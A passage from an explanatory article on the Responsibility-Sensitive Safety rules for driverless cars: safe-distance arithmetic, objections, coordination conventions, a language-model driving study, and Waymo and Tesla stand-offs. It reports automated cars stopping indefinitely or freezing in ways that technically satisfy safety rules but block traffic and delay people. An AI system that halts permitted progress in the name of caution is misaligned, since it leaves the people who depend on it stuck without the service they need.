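or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v* and *u*, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* during that time and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

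Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared.

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car before it brakes | 10.25 m |
| Rear car while it brakes | 44.1 m |
| Front car while it brakes | 25 m |
| Safe distance (10.25 + 44.1 − 25) | 29.35 m |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has to brake at a rate of at least *b* after its response time, until the gap is safe again. RSS has similar distances and responses for sideways movement.

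Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all cars on a multi-lane road follow these rules, there will be no collisions. Before two cars can collide, the distance between them must become unsafe. At that moment, they still have just enough room for the response that the formula assumes. That response returns them to a safe distance or stops them before they collide, and the same reasoning applies whenever the distance becomes unsafe again. A car can consider each of the others separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, so the rules never give it conflicting limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also extend the rules to junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view.

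### Objections to the rules

The proof depends on *B*, the hardest braking to expect from the car in front, which the rear car cannot know. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and the gap is 5 metres too short for the worst case. A designer could remove this risk by making *B* infinite, so that the rear car treats every car in front as standing still. The safe distance would then be about 54 metres, and a lane of 5-metre cars could carry only about 1,200 an hour instead of about 2,100. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. Designers of software components make a similar trade-off when they assume that other components will meet their specifications.

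RSS also guarantees only that a car won't cause an accident, so people can still be hurt in accidents involving cars that follow its rules. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible under the rules. It still has to avoid the accident if it can do so without causing another.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. The paper adds a logic of obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of the objection by using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the rules prevent collisions along a lane. The proof does not cover sideways movement. The paper also turns the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

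For cars that wait for each other, the most important gap in the theorem is that it does not guarantee progress. Two cars that never move again still satisfy it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did want to avoid needless waiting, and they reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. But when two cars meet head-on in a lane, their rules require both to brake to a full stop, after which each may only back away from the other. In an unstructured space such as a car park, two cars that have stopped too close together may also only drive apart. If something behind each car prevents this, both can stay stopped forever without breaking the rules.

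### Which side to choose

Caution helps little when two drivers have to make matching choices. Suppose both get 1 if they move to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. Either side could be wrong, so the maximin strategy is to choose at random, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2. Two maximin drivers get that amount, while two drivers who follow the same convention get 1. This is why the policies that shared a robot needed a convention.

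In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when two drivers follow different conventions. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. GPT-4 Vision described each traffic scene to the two copies, which then decided what to do.

The two specialised models failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both specialised models had the same goal and followed their training, so testing either one among drivers who shared its convention might not have revealed the problem. The failure rate isn't an estimate for real traffic, because the researchers built the conflict into the training and the models are now old. Hammond and colleagues also note that cars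 would avoid the problem if they could tell each other in time which way they were going to move.

### Stand-offs on the street

On December 6, 2025, three empty Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. A resident's video shows two cars that seem to have touched and a third that can't get past. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo confirmed that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. A man in a yellow vest eventually came to deal with them.

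It is less clear why the cars stayed where they were. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reported that the third car appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two, but this is an inference from the video. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* suggested either that one car would have had to reverse illegally or that Waymo's cars wait for an employee after any contact. Waymo confirmed neither explanation in its statement to KTVU. If the second is right, two of the cars were waiting for a person, not for each other. Having the same operator was not enough to keep the three cars from blocking the road.

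In November 2026, driverless cars from two companies got into a stand-off in Austin. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported it from the photos and account of a passenger in the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi. The photos show a Waymo stopped head-on in front of the Cybercab and another right behind it. The passenger said the first Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane. Alvarez gives no statement from either company and doesn't say how long the cars stood there or how they got away.

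Under RSS, both the Cybercab and the Waymo in front of it would have had to stop, and could then only have backed away from each other. Because there was a car right behind the Cybercab, only the Waymo in front might have had room to back up. Alvarez's report doesn't show whether either company's software contains such a rule, or whether the cars were waiting for each other.

Driverless cars can also stop in large numbers because they lose a signal they normally rely on, rather than because of each other. When a power failure turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets across the city, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported.

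None of this means the cars are dangerous. Alvarez cites Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. But crash statistics don't include the time other people lose behind a stopped car. A San Francisco resident who spoke to KTVU about repeated Waymo traffic jams near a garage put the delay at 10 to 15 minutes.
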